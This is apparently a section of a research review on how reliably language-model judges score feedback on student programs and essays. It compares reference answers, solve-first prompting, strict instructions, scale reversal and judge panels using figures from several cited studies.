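### Which explanations researchers have tested on feedback

Only the first explanation has support from an experiment on feedback, in which giving judges a correct description of the bug made them more accurate. For surface features, the evidence from feedback is a comparison with students' ratings, and the experiments on them used other kinds of text. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with literal reading but don't test it. For feedback, a general lean toward "yes" is still conjecture, and so is any estimate of how many apparent mistakes come from wrong labels. Testing for the lean would require asking a judge about the same comments twice, with "yes" as the favorable answer and then as the unfavorable one. A second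 expert could check for wrong labels by reviewing the comments that every judge accepted.

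## Does it help if the judge solves the problem first or is given the answer?

Most judges agree much better with human experts when the prompt includes a correct description of the student's bug. It is less certain that judges improve when they work out the bug themselves, because no study of programming feedback seems to have compared that method with direct scoring. Koutcheme and colleagues used both methods in their Python study, which provided the evidence that GPT-4o judges better when given the right answer.

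### The two prompts

In solve-first grading, the judge starts with the assignment, the test cases and the student's program, and lists the bugs and their fixes. Only then does it see the feedback it has to score. In paraphrase, the prompt runs:

> You teach introductory Python. Here are an assignment, its tests and a student's program that fails some of them. List the bugs that cause the failures, then the fixes.
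>
> *(Once the judge has written its list:)* Here is a teaching assistant's list of bugs and fixes. Compare it with your own in writing, then answer yes or no on each criterion.

In reference-based grading, the judge doesn't write a list of its own. A correct one is already in the prompt:

> You teach introductory Python. Here are an assignment, its tests, a student's program that fails some of them, and a correct description of the bug and its fixes. Here is a teaching assistant's list. Write a comparison of the list with the correct description, then answer yes or no on each criterion.

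Both prompts build on ones that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues designed for grading answers to mathematics questions (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

### What the correct description changed

The 57 faulty programs came from a public benchmark for tutoring beginners. Each had a single bug, and the benchmark supplied a description of it and possible fixes. Eight models each commented on every program, which gave 456 pieces of feedback. Two of the researchers labelled the feedback on the six criteria. They both labelled the first batch, where they agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.54), and then split the rest, so most of the feedback has only one person's labels.

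| Judge | Kappa, solve-first | Kappa, reference-based |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Five of the seven judges gained between 0.23 and 0.29. The two best ended above the 0.54 that the humans reached before discussing the criteria, so this doesn't show that these judges are better than a person.

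The gains differed by criterion. The next table gives F0.5 scores for three judges, with the solve-first score before the arrow and the reference-based score after it. For comparison, the third column gives the score, calculated from the human labels, of a judge that always gives the more common verdict.

| Criterion | Humans accepted | Same verdict every time | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
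|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation accurate | 78% | 0.64 (yes) | 0.72 → 0.88 | 0.69 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| Explanation selective | 24% | 0.61 (no) | 0.78 → 0.87 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.14 → 0.64 |
| Explanation clear | 87% | 0.78 (yes) | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.81 → 0.79 |
| Fixes accurate | 76% | 0.61 (yes) | 0.72 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.63 → 0.68 |
| Fixes selective | 26% | 0.58 (no) | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.19 → 0.61 |
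| Fixes clear | 86% | 0.76 (yes) | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.81 → 0.77 |

Across all seven judges, judgments of selectivity improved most, by 0.17 for explanations and 0.15 for fixes. Judgments of accuracy improved by 0.09 and 0.06, and judgments of clarity by only about 0.01. Knowing the bug helps little in judging clarity, because feedback can be clear even when it is wrong. No judge did much better on clarity than one that always answered yes.

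Mistral's selectivity score rose from 0.14, which means it approved nearly every explanation, to 0.64 with the reference. But rejecting every explanation would have scored 0.61, so Mistral may simply have changed from approving almost everything to rejecting most of it, without becoming much better at telling good explanations from bad. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored far enough above what rejecting everything would score that their improvement must be real.

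The kappas are harder to interpret, because the paper gives one figure per judge without explaining how it combines the six criteria. A judge that read no feedback and always answered no on the two selectivity criteria and yes on the other four could score about 0.55 if the researchers pooled all the verdicts, but would score zero if they averaged six separate kappas.

Phi-3-mini didn't gain at all. When Koutcheme and colleagues read its reasoning, they found that it relied too much on exact matches with the reference. If the reference says that a loop skips the first element, and the feedback tells the student to start the loop at zero, a judge this literal may not recognise that both make the same point. It would then reject good feedback, making it too harsh instead of too generous. The researchers suspect that the model is too small to compare answers more flexibly.

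The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the first version of Koutcheme and colleagues' study, from July 2024, providing the reference raised GPT-4o's kappa only from 0.30 to 0.33, but it raised Llama 3 70B's from 0.09 to 0.40 and Phi-3-mini's by 0.08. For the November version, the researchers added a feedback writer, replaced the Llama models with newer ones and changed the labelling rules. For example, an explanation no longer failed for including an extra point if it said the point was irrelevant. The researchers don't say which change raised GPT-4o's gain from 0.03 to 0.26.

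### GPT-4o already knew the bug

Missed bugs can hardly explain GPT-4o's gain from the reference, though they are the obvious explanation for the judges' gains. As a feedback writer, GPT-4o correctly explained the bug in 98% of the programs, and as a solve-first judge it wrote its list with the same prompt and settings. The correct bug was therefore almost always on its list already, yet the reference still raised its score for judging accuracy from 0.72 to 0.88.

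The list often included irrelevant points, and only 44% of GPT-4o's explanations were free of them. The stronger models often added suggestions about performance, such as replacing a loop with a built-in function. A judge that compares feedback with a list like this may approve the same irrelevant suggestion in the feedback, or mark down a good comment for leaving it out. The self-judgment results are consistent with this. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B each gained about twice as much from the reference when judging their own feedback as when judging other models' feedback. The extra points in the reference and the feedback would have been most alike when a model judged its own feedback.

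The judge could also see from the reference what the annotators counted as a bug, because they had labelled the feedback by comparing it with the same description. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing what the annotators were looking for, and not from understanding the student's program better. So the experiment is at least as good evidence that judges and teachers define errors differently as it is that judges overlook errors. A reference might also help less if its writer and the person who labelled the feedback disagreed about what deserves a comment.

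### What solving first adds

In the Python study, all the judges without a reference solved the problem first, so the study can't show whether solving first is better than scoring directly. Koutcheme and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare other prompting strategies. Their earlier Dart study used direct scoring, and GPT-4's kappas there were on either side of the 0.34 that GPT-4o reached by solving first. But the two studies differ in programming language, criteria, judge, annotators, feedback writers and the number of errors per program, so comparing them doesn't show whether solving first helps, hurts or makes no difference.

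Zheng and colleagues tested both approaches on ten math questions. GPT-4 compared two models' answers to each question twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. With an ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. It failed in 6 cases when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading. It failed in 3 when it first solved the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and its solution was then included in the judging prompt.

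The first improvement is large, although it was measured on only ten questions. The difference between six failures and three could easily be due to chance, but Zheng and colleagues saw a reason for it. GPT-4 often repeated the exact mistake in the answers it was grading, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. The order of the steps may therefore matter, and a judge of feedback should probably write its list before it sees the feedback, as in Koutcheme and colleagues' prompt.

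A larger test, in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. Experts marked 1,200 answers by six models to 160 finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Five of the models then judged whether each answer was correct, with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person. The table shows the five judges' average agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

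| | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge had answered correctly | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Questions the judge had answered wrongly | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The judge's own answer made almost no difference, while the human reference helped on both groups of questions. The judges could reason before their verdict even without a reference, so these figures measure only the added benefit of a full solution, not the benefit of reasoning first. Solving first helped judges choose the better of two answers if they could answer the question, but scoring a single piece of feedback is more like marking one answer than comparing two.

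The 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested also reasoned step by step and saw a worked example, but most were still far too lenient. The prompt included the comments from the start, so a judge could copy a wrong diagnosis while listing the student's mistakes. The corrected program in the prompt wasn't an independent check either, because the model that wrote the comments also wrote the program, and the same misunderstanding could have affected both. Jain and colleagues didn't test the prompt without these steps, so step-by-step reasoning may have reduced the bias even though it didn't eliminate it.

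The form of the reasoning may matter too. In *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a study of competition mathematics, unconstrained reasoning often made judges less consistent and had no significant effect on how well they graded, while structured reasoning often improved their agreement with human grades. Solving the problem first is a simple way to structure reasoning, so developers have some reason to try it, but they should test it on human-labeled feedback before relying on it.

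No replication of the Python feedback study appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest later result is in *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), in which Gemini 3 Pro judged models' written plans for solving competitive programming problems. These plans, like bug explanations, are prose about programs. The judge was given a correct write-up of each problem's solution. It agreed strongly with an expert on whether a plan was correct, moderately on why a plan was wrong, and less consistently on how serious the fault was. But the study didn't test the judge without the write-up, so the result doesn't show how much the write-up affected agreement.

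### Who writes the references

A reference for feedback has to describe what is wrong with a particular student's program, so someone who can diagnose the program has to write or check the reference. This work is most worthwhile when a developer is comparing models, because the same descriptions can be reused for each one. In the Python study, 57 descriptions covered 456 pieces of feedback, and they would also work for any new model. At ten minutes each, describing the errors in Jain and colleagues' 366 programs would take 61 hours, but it would only have to be done once, while labelling the comments took about 40 hours for every model. In a live course every program is new, and a teacher who has already written down what is wrong with it could send that description to the student.

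A model can write the first draft of a reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues compared references on questions where people had confirmed that GPT-4o's answer was correct. Judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.46 without a reference. The researchers conclude that checking a model's answers is sufficient, but warn that judges may favour their own answers more when they use them as references. For bug descriptions, the figures for GPT-4o suggest that the checker would mostly have to delete irrelevant points.

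Giving a judge unchecked reference answers is risky. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers in a popular benchmark were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. When they deliberately gave judges wrong references, the average kappa fell to 0.21, well below the value without any reference, mainly because the judges rejected correct answers. If the reference is an incomplete list of a student's errors, the judge might reject a comment for mentioning a real error that isn't on the list, or approve one that overlooks that error.

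Judges don't always follow a correct reference. They often fail to follow one that contradicts what they learned in training, but *Judging Against the Reference* reports that this problem nearly disappears when the reference agrees with what they learned. The failures evidently come from the conflict rather than from an inability to compare an answer with the reference. Conflicting references can still help, since human references in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment helped most on the questions that the judges had got wrong.

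Unit tests can replace part of a reference. Suppose feedback on the earlier program for counting scores of 50 or higher mentions only one of its two errors. If a developer applies the suggested fix and reruns the tests, the program will still fail, so the developer can tell the feedback is incomplete without using a judge. Tests are much worse at catching invented errors, because a program with an unnecessary change can still pass. They also can't check whether an explanation is true.

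*Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) describes a partly automatic way to evaluate feedback by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which people still have to read some of the feedback. If the feedback follows a minimal structure, the method gives a lower bound on the share that is wrong. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4 is given the failing test cases and possible fixes to write a hint, and GPT-3.5 then validates the hint.

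A model solution takes even less work, because a teacher writes it once per assignment. Jain and colleagues would have needed only 69 model solutions. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to grade students' code rather than feedback on it. A professor supplied one model solution for a Java exam that 350 students had taken, and a rubric divided each method into small steps worth one or two marks.

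A model solution shows what a correct program looks like but doesn't explain why a student's program fails. In the Eedi mathematics study, GPT-4 had a worked solution to every question and still credited feedback with identifying the student's error far too often. A model solution is probably enough when the student took the same approach and the faulty line is easy to spot. If the student used a different approach, the judge could mistake a legitimate difference for a bug.

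### When feedback has no single right answer

There are many good ways to comment on an essay. *FeedEval* (2026) raises this as a problem for older automatic measures, which score feedback by its resemblance to a reference text. It instead trains a separate evaluator for each of three aspects of quality. A language model judge given a teacher's comment as a reference can recognise the same idea in different words, but it may still treat that comment as the only correct one.

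*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found a related problem with news summaries. Judges that saw the original article were much better at finding errors in a summary than judges that saw only the summary. A correct reference summary was no substitute for the article. Seeing the article improved precision (the share of a judge's complaints that pointed to a real error), but adding a reference summary beside it removed 82% of that improvement. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

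For essay feedback, this suggests showing the judge the essay and the assignment, but not a teacher's model comment. The prompt can still include facts about the student's work, such as a quotation the student misread, because they stay true however the feedback is worded. Kumar and colleagues also found that judges made far fewer false complaints when the prompt stated the requirements the text had to meet. False complaints fell by another seventh when the judge had to cite a numbered sentence from the source for each complaint. These measures mainly stop a judge from being too harsh. To limit generosity, a developer could require the judge, before approving feedback, to quote the essay passage that supports each point, though Kumar and colleagues tested citations only for complaints.

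## Do examples, separate calls or a reworded rubric make the judge stricter?

Developers can make a judge stricter by changing its prompt, but in controlled tests the stricter judge was often no more accurate. Those tests covered exam answers, essays and chatbot replies. Nobody appears to have run a test on feedback that changed only one feature of the prompt.

### Separate calls

In several of the feedback studies, including the Finnish one, the judge scored all the criteria in one response. Each score then became part of the model's input for the next, so a favorable first score could raise the later ones.

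Huynh and colleagues tested whether separate requests help, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In the first, the models scored school essays from the older ASAP collection on four or five criteria. In the second, called instruction-following, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether a chatbot's reply met each part of its instructions, such as including exactly two tables. Three experts had answered the same questions about 250 replies.

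The researchers tested three versions of each rubric. The batch version put all the criteria in one request, and the separate version used one request per criterion. The edited version also used separate requests, but added background about the task and three examples with human scores (one high, one medium and one low). The researchers compared the judges with the same human scores each time.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which shows how similarly the judge and the humans ranked the texts. To test whether two versions differed, they used bootstrapping, redrawing the sample at random 1,000 times and recalculating the difference in tau each time. They called the difference significant if the middle 95% of the results excluded zero, and used a wider interval when comparing all three versions. The table shows some of the results.

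| Task and criterion | GPT-4o: batch | GPT-4o: separate | GPT-4o: edited | Llama: batch | Llama: separate | Llama: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |
| Persuasive essays, word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Persuasive essays, conventions | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.487 |
| Essays about a story, content | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.693 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
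| Essays about an excerpt, language | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.496 | 0.542 | 0.547 |

Separate calls nearly tripled both models' tau on instruction-following. On the essays, Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of the 13 criteria, while GPT-4o did significantly better on only six and significantly worse on four. Three of those four criteria came first or second in the batch, where few earlier answers could have interfered.

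Huynh and colleagues also found that the models' instruction-following answers leaned heavily towards "yes" in batch calls and were more like the humans' answers in separate calls. This is the only observation in the study that bears directly on generosity. GPT-4 may have approved too many of the Finnish comments partly because it answered three questions at once, but Huynh and colleagues don't report rates of wrongful approval, so their study can't show how large such an effect is.

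Separate calls are not enough to remove a positive bias. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a grading tool that makes one call per criterion by default. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the tool gave 100 chatbot conversations scores that averaged 0.17 points too high on a scale from 0 to 1, though they correlated at 0.81 with the reference scores. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so the size of this bias is uncertain.

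### Scored examples

The edited rubric gave GPT-4o a significantly higher tau than separate calls alone on all 13 essay criteria. Both versions used separate calls, so the gain must come from the examples or the added background. Llama improved significantly on only two criteria and got worse on three. On instruction-following, the edited rubric made no significant difference for either model.

The examples may have helped more with essays because they answered the same writing prompt as the essay being scored, while the instruction-following examples came with different instructions and questions. If so, a judge of feedback would need examples from the same exercise, and a teacher would have to score new ones for each exercise.

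Examples had small effects in other tests. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark chemistry answers, adding five examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of its 819 verdicts, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. On the chatbot conversations, removing three examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each version only once, so chance could explain differences this small.

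Examples can also change scores in unintended ways. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began the research in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after they added one example of a four-point answer to a prompt for judging a financial assistant, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. Rao and Callison-Burch's tool balances its examples between passes and failures so that the mix doesn't influence how often the judge gives a pass. This precaution seems sensible for feedback, where a random handful of examples might include no bad comments.

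### Why a higher tau doesn't mean a stricter judge

Tau doesn't change when all scores rise or fall by the same amount, so the gains in tau that Huynh and colleagues found don't show whether the judge became more generous, less generous or neither.

A judge can also do well on their instruction-following figures while being too generous, because the figures are based on the probability that the model gave to "yes" and not on its final answer. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every requirement that a reply meets and 0.7 for every requirement that it misses. Its tau is 1, but its most likely answer is always "yes", so a developer who sees only the answers would never see a rejection. With access to the probabilities, the developer could get every verdict right by counting only those above 0.8 as approvals.

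### Longer prompts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured whether judges erred by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. Ten recent models checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard exam questions, with the correct answer included in the prompt. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the judges' errors were wrongful acceptances. With a long, detailed prompt, the share was 52%, and it fell for nine of the ten models.

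Accuracy hardly changed between prompts and averaged 96.5%. A judge with that accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With the minimal prompt, about 17 of those errors would be wrongful acceptances and 4 wrongful rejections. With the long prompt, about 11 would be wrongful acceptances and 10 wrongful rejections. The judge would catch six more wrong answers but reject six more right ones. That could still be worthwhile for feedback if a wrong comment does more harm to a student than a missing comment.

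The long prompt combined detailed instructions, general principles, a step-by-step procedure and extra examples, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the judges stricter. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrongful acceptances with every prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the model may have favored answers from another Gemini model. Longer prompts don't always make judges stricter. Kucia and colleagues found that a full rubric made essay judges less harsh when the judges gave only one overall score.

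The way the researchers chose the correct verdicts also limits what the test can show. They counted an answer as correct if at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and prompt settings agreed on it, and people decided only the remaining 47 cases. An error that nearly all the judges shared would therefore have counted as correct. Jain and colleagues' judges often made errors of that kind.

### Telling the judge to be strict

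Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested a strict instruction while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The models graded students' code in two university exams, one on computer vision with 570 students and one on machine learning with 1,038. Two people had graded every submission. The neutral prompt called the model "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict prompt called it harsh and told it to give incomplete or faulty work the minimum defensible score, and never to give partial credit for a task that didn't run correctly.

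The table shows the average error of four commercial models, measured against the mean of the two human scores. The last row shows how far the two human scores differed.

| | Vision exam (35 points): neutral | Vision exam: strict | Machine learning exam (about 65 points): neutral | Machine learning exam: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
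| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |
| Two humans | 2.61 | – | 5.13 | – |

The strict prompt harmed open models far more. On the vision exam, it improved none of the 17 that Habibullah and colleagues tested, and 14 ended up with an average error of at least 8 points. Three gave nearly every student zero. On the machine learning exam, seven of the 17 became more accurate, and these seven had been giving marks that were too high. In general, the more generous a model had been, the more the strict prompt helped (the correlation between original bias and change in error was −0.73).

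So the instruction mostly lowered scores, whether or not they were already too high. Similarly, a lenient prompt reduced GPT-5.4's average error on the vision exam from 4.69 to 2.69 points because the model had been scoring students 4.45 points too low on average.

The harsh tone mattered much less than the rules. In a closer test of three open models, calling the model harsh without adding the rules changed the error by less than two points, while the ban on partial credit alone made two of the three stop grading. The information in the prompt can also matter. When the researchers removed the model solution, Gemini Flash-Lite went from scoring the vision exam 1.8 points too low to scoring it 3.3 points too high.

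Judges of programming feedback are usually too generous, so a strict instruction is more likely to help them than to help an essay judge that is already harsh. But a rule such as "reject any comment that is not completely correct" resembles the ban on partial credit, and it might make a judge reject nearly everything. The judge's true negative rate would then be close to 100% even though it wrongly rejected most good comments, so a developer who tries such a rule needs to check it on good comments as well as bad ones.

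### Listing faults and quoting evidence

Many prompts contain strict wording that their writers never tested separately. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) told their judges to be strict, and in most prompts reserved the top score for work in which it was hard to find any flaw. They were studying a different question and kept this wording constant, so their results don't show whether it had any effect.

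Another common suggestion is to have the judge list the faults in a text before scoring it. There seems to be no controlled test of this, on feedback or on anything similar. The nearest evidence is about explanations in general. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges decide whether medical chatbot replies met certain criteria. The judges agreed less with physicians when they used an official grading prompt that asks for an explanation before the verdict. Their F1 score, averaged over the two verdicts, was 0.062 lower than with the plain rubric.

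However, the official prompt may have differed in other ways. In the two replies by Claude Haiku 4.5 that Han and Kim print, the verdict comes before the explanation, so it isn't clear that the judges reasoned first. Asking a judge for faults may also lead it to invent some, as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did when they searched Java programs for errors.

Requiring the judge to cite evidence has somewhat better support. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. For each item, the judge decides whether the quality is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program then checks the citations where it can. On American school essays, GPT-4o reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.71 with RULERS and 0.44 when it only gave a score.

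Most of that gain may come from something other than the evidence, because RULERS also adjusts its final scores using 200 human-scored texts, and direct scoring wasn't adjusted in this comparison. Hong and colleagues report that agreement falls when they remove the evidence requirement, but better agreement doesn't show that requiring evidence makes a judge less generous.

A program can check that a quotation exists, but not that it supports the judge's verdict. This check could still help with programming feedback, because a fifth of the invalid comments in Jain and colleagues' study referred to nonexistent code. If the judge had to quote the line each comment was about, a program could reject any comment whose line it couldn't find. Comments about something missing from the code would need an exception.

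### The order, labels and direction of the scale

A judge's scores can also depend on how the prompt presents the scale. Li and colleagues had five models score chatbot replies from 1 to 5, then changed only the scale's layout. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals.

Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed GPT-4o's score for 20% to 24% of the replies, depending on the collection, and up to 46% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Some of these scores would have changed anyway, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how many. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave news summaries a different score about 10% of the time when they repeated the same prompt.

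Li and colleagues recommend unusual layouts, such as a descending scale or letter grades, and advise against a random order. Their results only weakly support this advice. On the largest collection, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was highest with the random order, at 0.595, compared with 0.584 for the descending scale and 0.567 for the ordinary layout. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o slightly and made Qwen3-8B worse. More importantly for positivity bias, changing the order or labels left the overall distribution of scores much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B, so these changes are unlikely to make a generous judge strict.

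Adding a reference answer worth full marks had a much larger effect. It changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores and gave some of the best agreement with humans. References worth 1 to 4 points pulled several judges towards the same score. A prompt for judging feedback that includes just one example, a mediocre comment worth 3 out of 5, might therefore draw other comments towards 3. (A model comment of this kind is different from the description of the student's bug in reference-based grading.)

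The numbers on a rating scale can also shift average scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared models' ratings of how toxic sentences were with those of human volunteers, who used a scale from 1 to 7. When the models used a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than the volunteers did, after conversion to the volunteers' scale. The researchers think the models treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. Longer prompts reduced the problem.

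Kim and colleagues reversed the scale entirely, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They then converted each reversed score s back to 6 − s. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same rating either way. To allow for noise, they also ran the ordinary prompt twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary and a reversed run

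GPT-4o-mini gave news summaries the same score in 90% of cases when the prompt was unchanged, but in only 65% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and collection. The Llama judge of tutoring conversations that seemed to apply its scale backwards may have been an extreme case of the same problem.

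Reversing the scale can help show why a judge is generous. Suppose a comment deserves a 3. A judge that favors high numbers might give it 3.5 on the ordinary scale and also 3.5 on the reversed one, which converts to 2.5. The average is 3, so the error cancels. A judge that overrates the comment's quality would give it 3.5 on the ordinary scale and 2.5 on the reversed one, which converts to 3.5. The average is then 3.5, so the error remains. Kim and colleagues report how often the scores disagreed but not which direction produced the higher ones, so their results don't show which kind of generosity is more common.

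They recommend averaging the results of the ordinary and reversed prompts. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases compared with a single ordinary run, but it takes twice as many calls. In a fairer comparison, where every method got two runs, mixing the prompts was not clearly better than both running the ordinary prompt twice and running the reversed prompt twice in any of the 20 cases. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from averaging.

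### Clarifying the rubric

An unclear rubric makes scoring harder for people as well as for model judges. When GPT-4o gave chatbot replies one overall score in a study by Huynh and colleagues, its tau with the human scores was 0.79 for replies that all three experts had scored the same and 0.22 for replies that all three had scored differently. Developers would benefit from a way to find and fix the unclear parts of a rubric without asking experts to score anything.

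Han and Kim tested reworded rubrics with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split each rubric into small clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, sometimes with examples, without seeing any human scores. For comparison, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses.

On news summaries, the new rubric made the judges agree more with each other, raising Krippendorff's alpha from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting the other clauses did not. Agreement with human experts did not improve (change in tau −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical replies and casual conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

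This is probably because a model rewriting an unclear clause doesn't know which of its possible meanings the human raters had in mind. Chen and colleagues' feedback rubric, for example, allowed either one point or zero for a comment that raised only a minor problem, and the human raters chose zero. If a model had rewritten the rubric to give one point, the judges might all have agreed on a score that was too generous. A developer can use disagreement between judges to find such a clause, but needs the human raters, or at least their instructions, to settle what it means.

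Han and Kim also found a problem with negative criteria, such as one requiring that a reply not ask the user any follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a test reply did ask such questions and so failed, but marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply, but gave no explanation. The criterion that feedback should not invent errors is also negative, and the same mistake would make a judge look generous when it had detected the fault. Scarlatos and colleagues' wording, which asked whether the feedback contained an incorrect statement, avoids this problem.

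### What a test on feedback would take

No controlled test on feedback has yet covered separate calls, scored examples, strict instructions, listing faults first, quoting evidence, changing the scale or clarifying the rubric. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A developer can run the same judge on the same labelled comments before and after changing one part of the prompt, then compare the true positive and true negative rates.

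Testing whether a change makes the judge stricter mainly requires enough bad comments. If a change raised the true negative rate from 25% to 40%, a test with separate sets of comments would need about 150 bad ones for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same comments for both prompts would usually take fewer. Jain and colleagues' experts have already labelled 453 invalid comments, which would be enough to test most of these recommendations one at a time.

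## What happens when several judges or several criteria are combined?

A majority vote among several judges can accept more bad feedback than any one of them would alone. Suppose three judges each accept 96% of good feedback and 75% of bad feedback, and make their mistakes independently. A bad comment passes the vote if at least two judges accept it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³, or about 84%, compared with 75% for a single judge.

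A minority veto rejects a comment when a small, fixed number of judges reject it. If one rejection is enough, a bad comment gets through only when all three judges accept it, which has a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. A good comment also needs all three acceptances, which has a probability of 0.96³, or 88%, so the veto rejects about 12% of good comments. The table applies these rules to the earlier mix of 925 good and 75 bad comments.

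| | One judge | Majority of three | Veto by any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good comments accepted | 888 | 921 | 818 |
| Bad comments accepted | 56 | 63 | 32 |
| Estimated share of good feedback (true value 92.5%) | 94.4% | 98.4% | 85.0% |

The usual argument for majority voting comes from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. But these judges are right about bad feedback only 25% of the time, so adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority vote of five such judges, if they were independent, would pass 90% of the bad comments.

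The veto keeps about 25 more bad comments away from students than one judge does, but it also withholds about 70 more good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad comment does roughly three times as much harm as withholding a good one. One judge estimates the overall quality of the feedback better here than either rule, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel.

### Two panels that judged programming feedback

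In their Python study, Koutcheme and colleagues used a panel of three small models, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and took the majority verdict on each criterion. The panel's kappa was 0.06, half that of its best member, Llama. When the judges had a correct description of the bug, the panel's kappa was 0.26, compared with 0.39 for Llama alone.

The panel fell furthest below Llama in judging whether explanations were selective, with an F0.5 score of 0.28 compared with Llama's 0.55. Mistral approved nearly every explanation, so when Llama rejected one, Phi-3-mini's approval was usually enough to overrule it. Koutcheme and colleagues give the same general reason, that two weak judges can overrule a stronger one.

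They also compare their result with a study by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of small models did better than a single large judge. They suggest that the earlier panel succeeded because its members were about as good as GPT-3.5 and the prompts included examples. The first explanation is not convincing, since GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only 0.02 in their own test, lower than any member of their panel.

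Jain and colleagues combined 14 judges, including much stronger ones. A majority vote, which required eight judges to accept a comment, caught only 19.2% of the bad comments in their Python data. Letting any four judges veto a comment caught 30.9%. The table compares these rules with the strictest single judge and a veto by any one of the 14. The one-judge veto figures follow from how often the judges were unanimous.

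| Rule | Good comments accepted | Bad comments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 14 | – | 19.2% |
| Veto by four | 95.5% | 30.9% |
| Veto by one | at least 58% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 83.8% | 53.5% |

No voting rule could have caught more than 74% of the bad comments, because every judge accepted the other 26%. Catching 74% could have meant rejecting up to 42% of the good comments.

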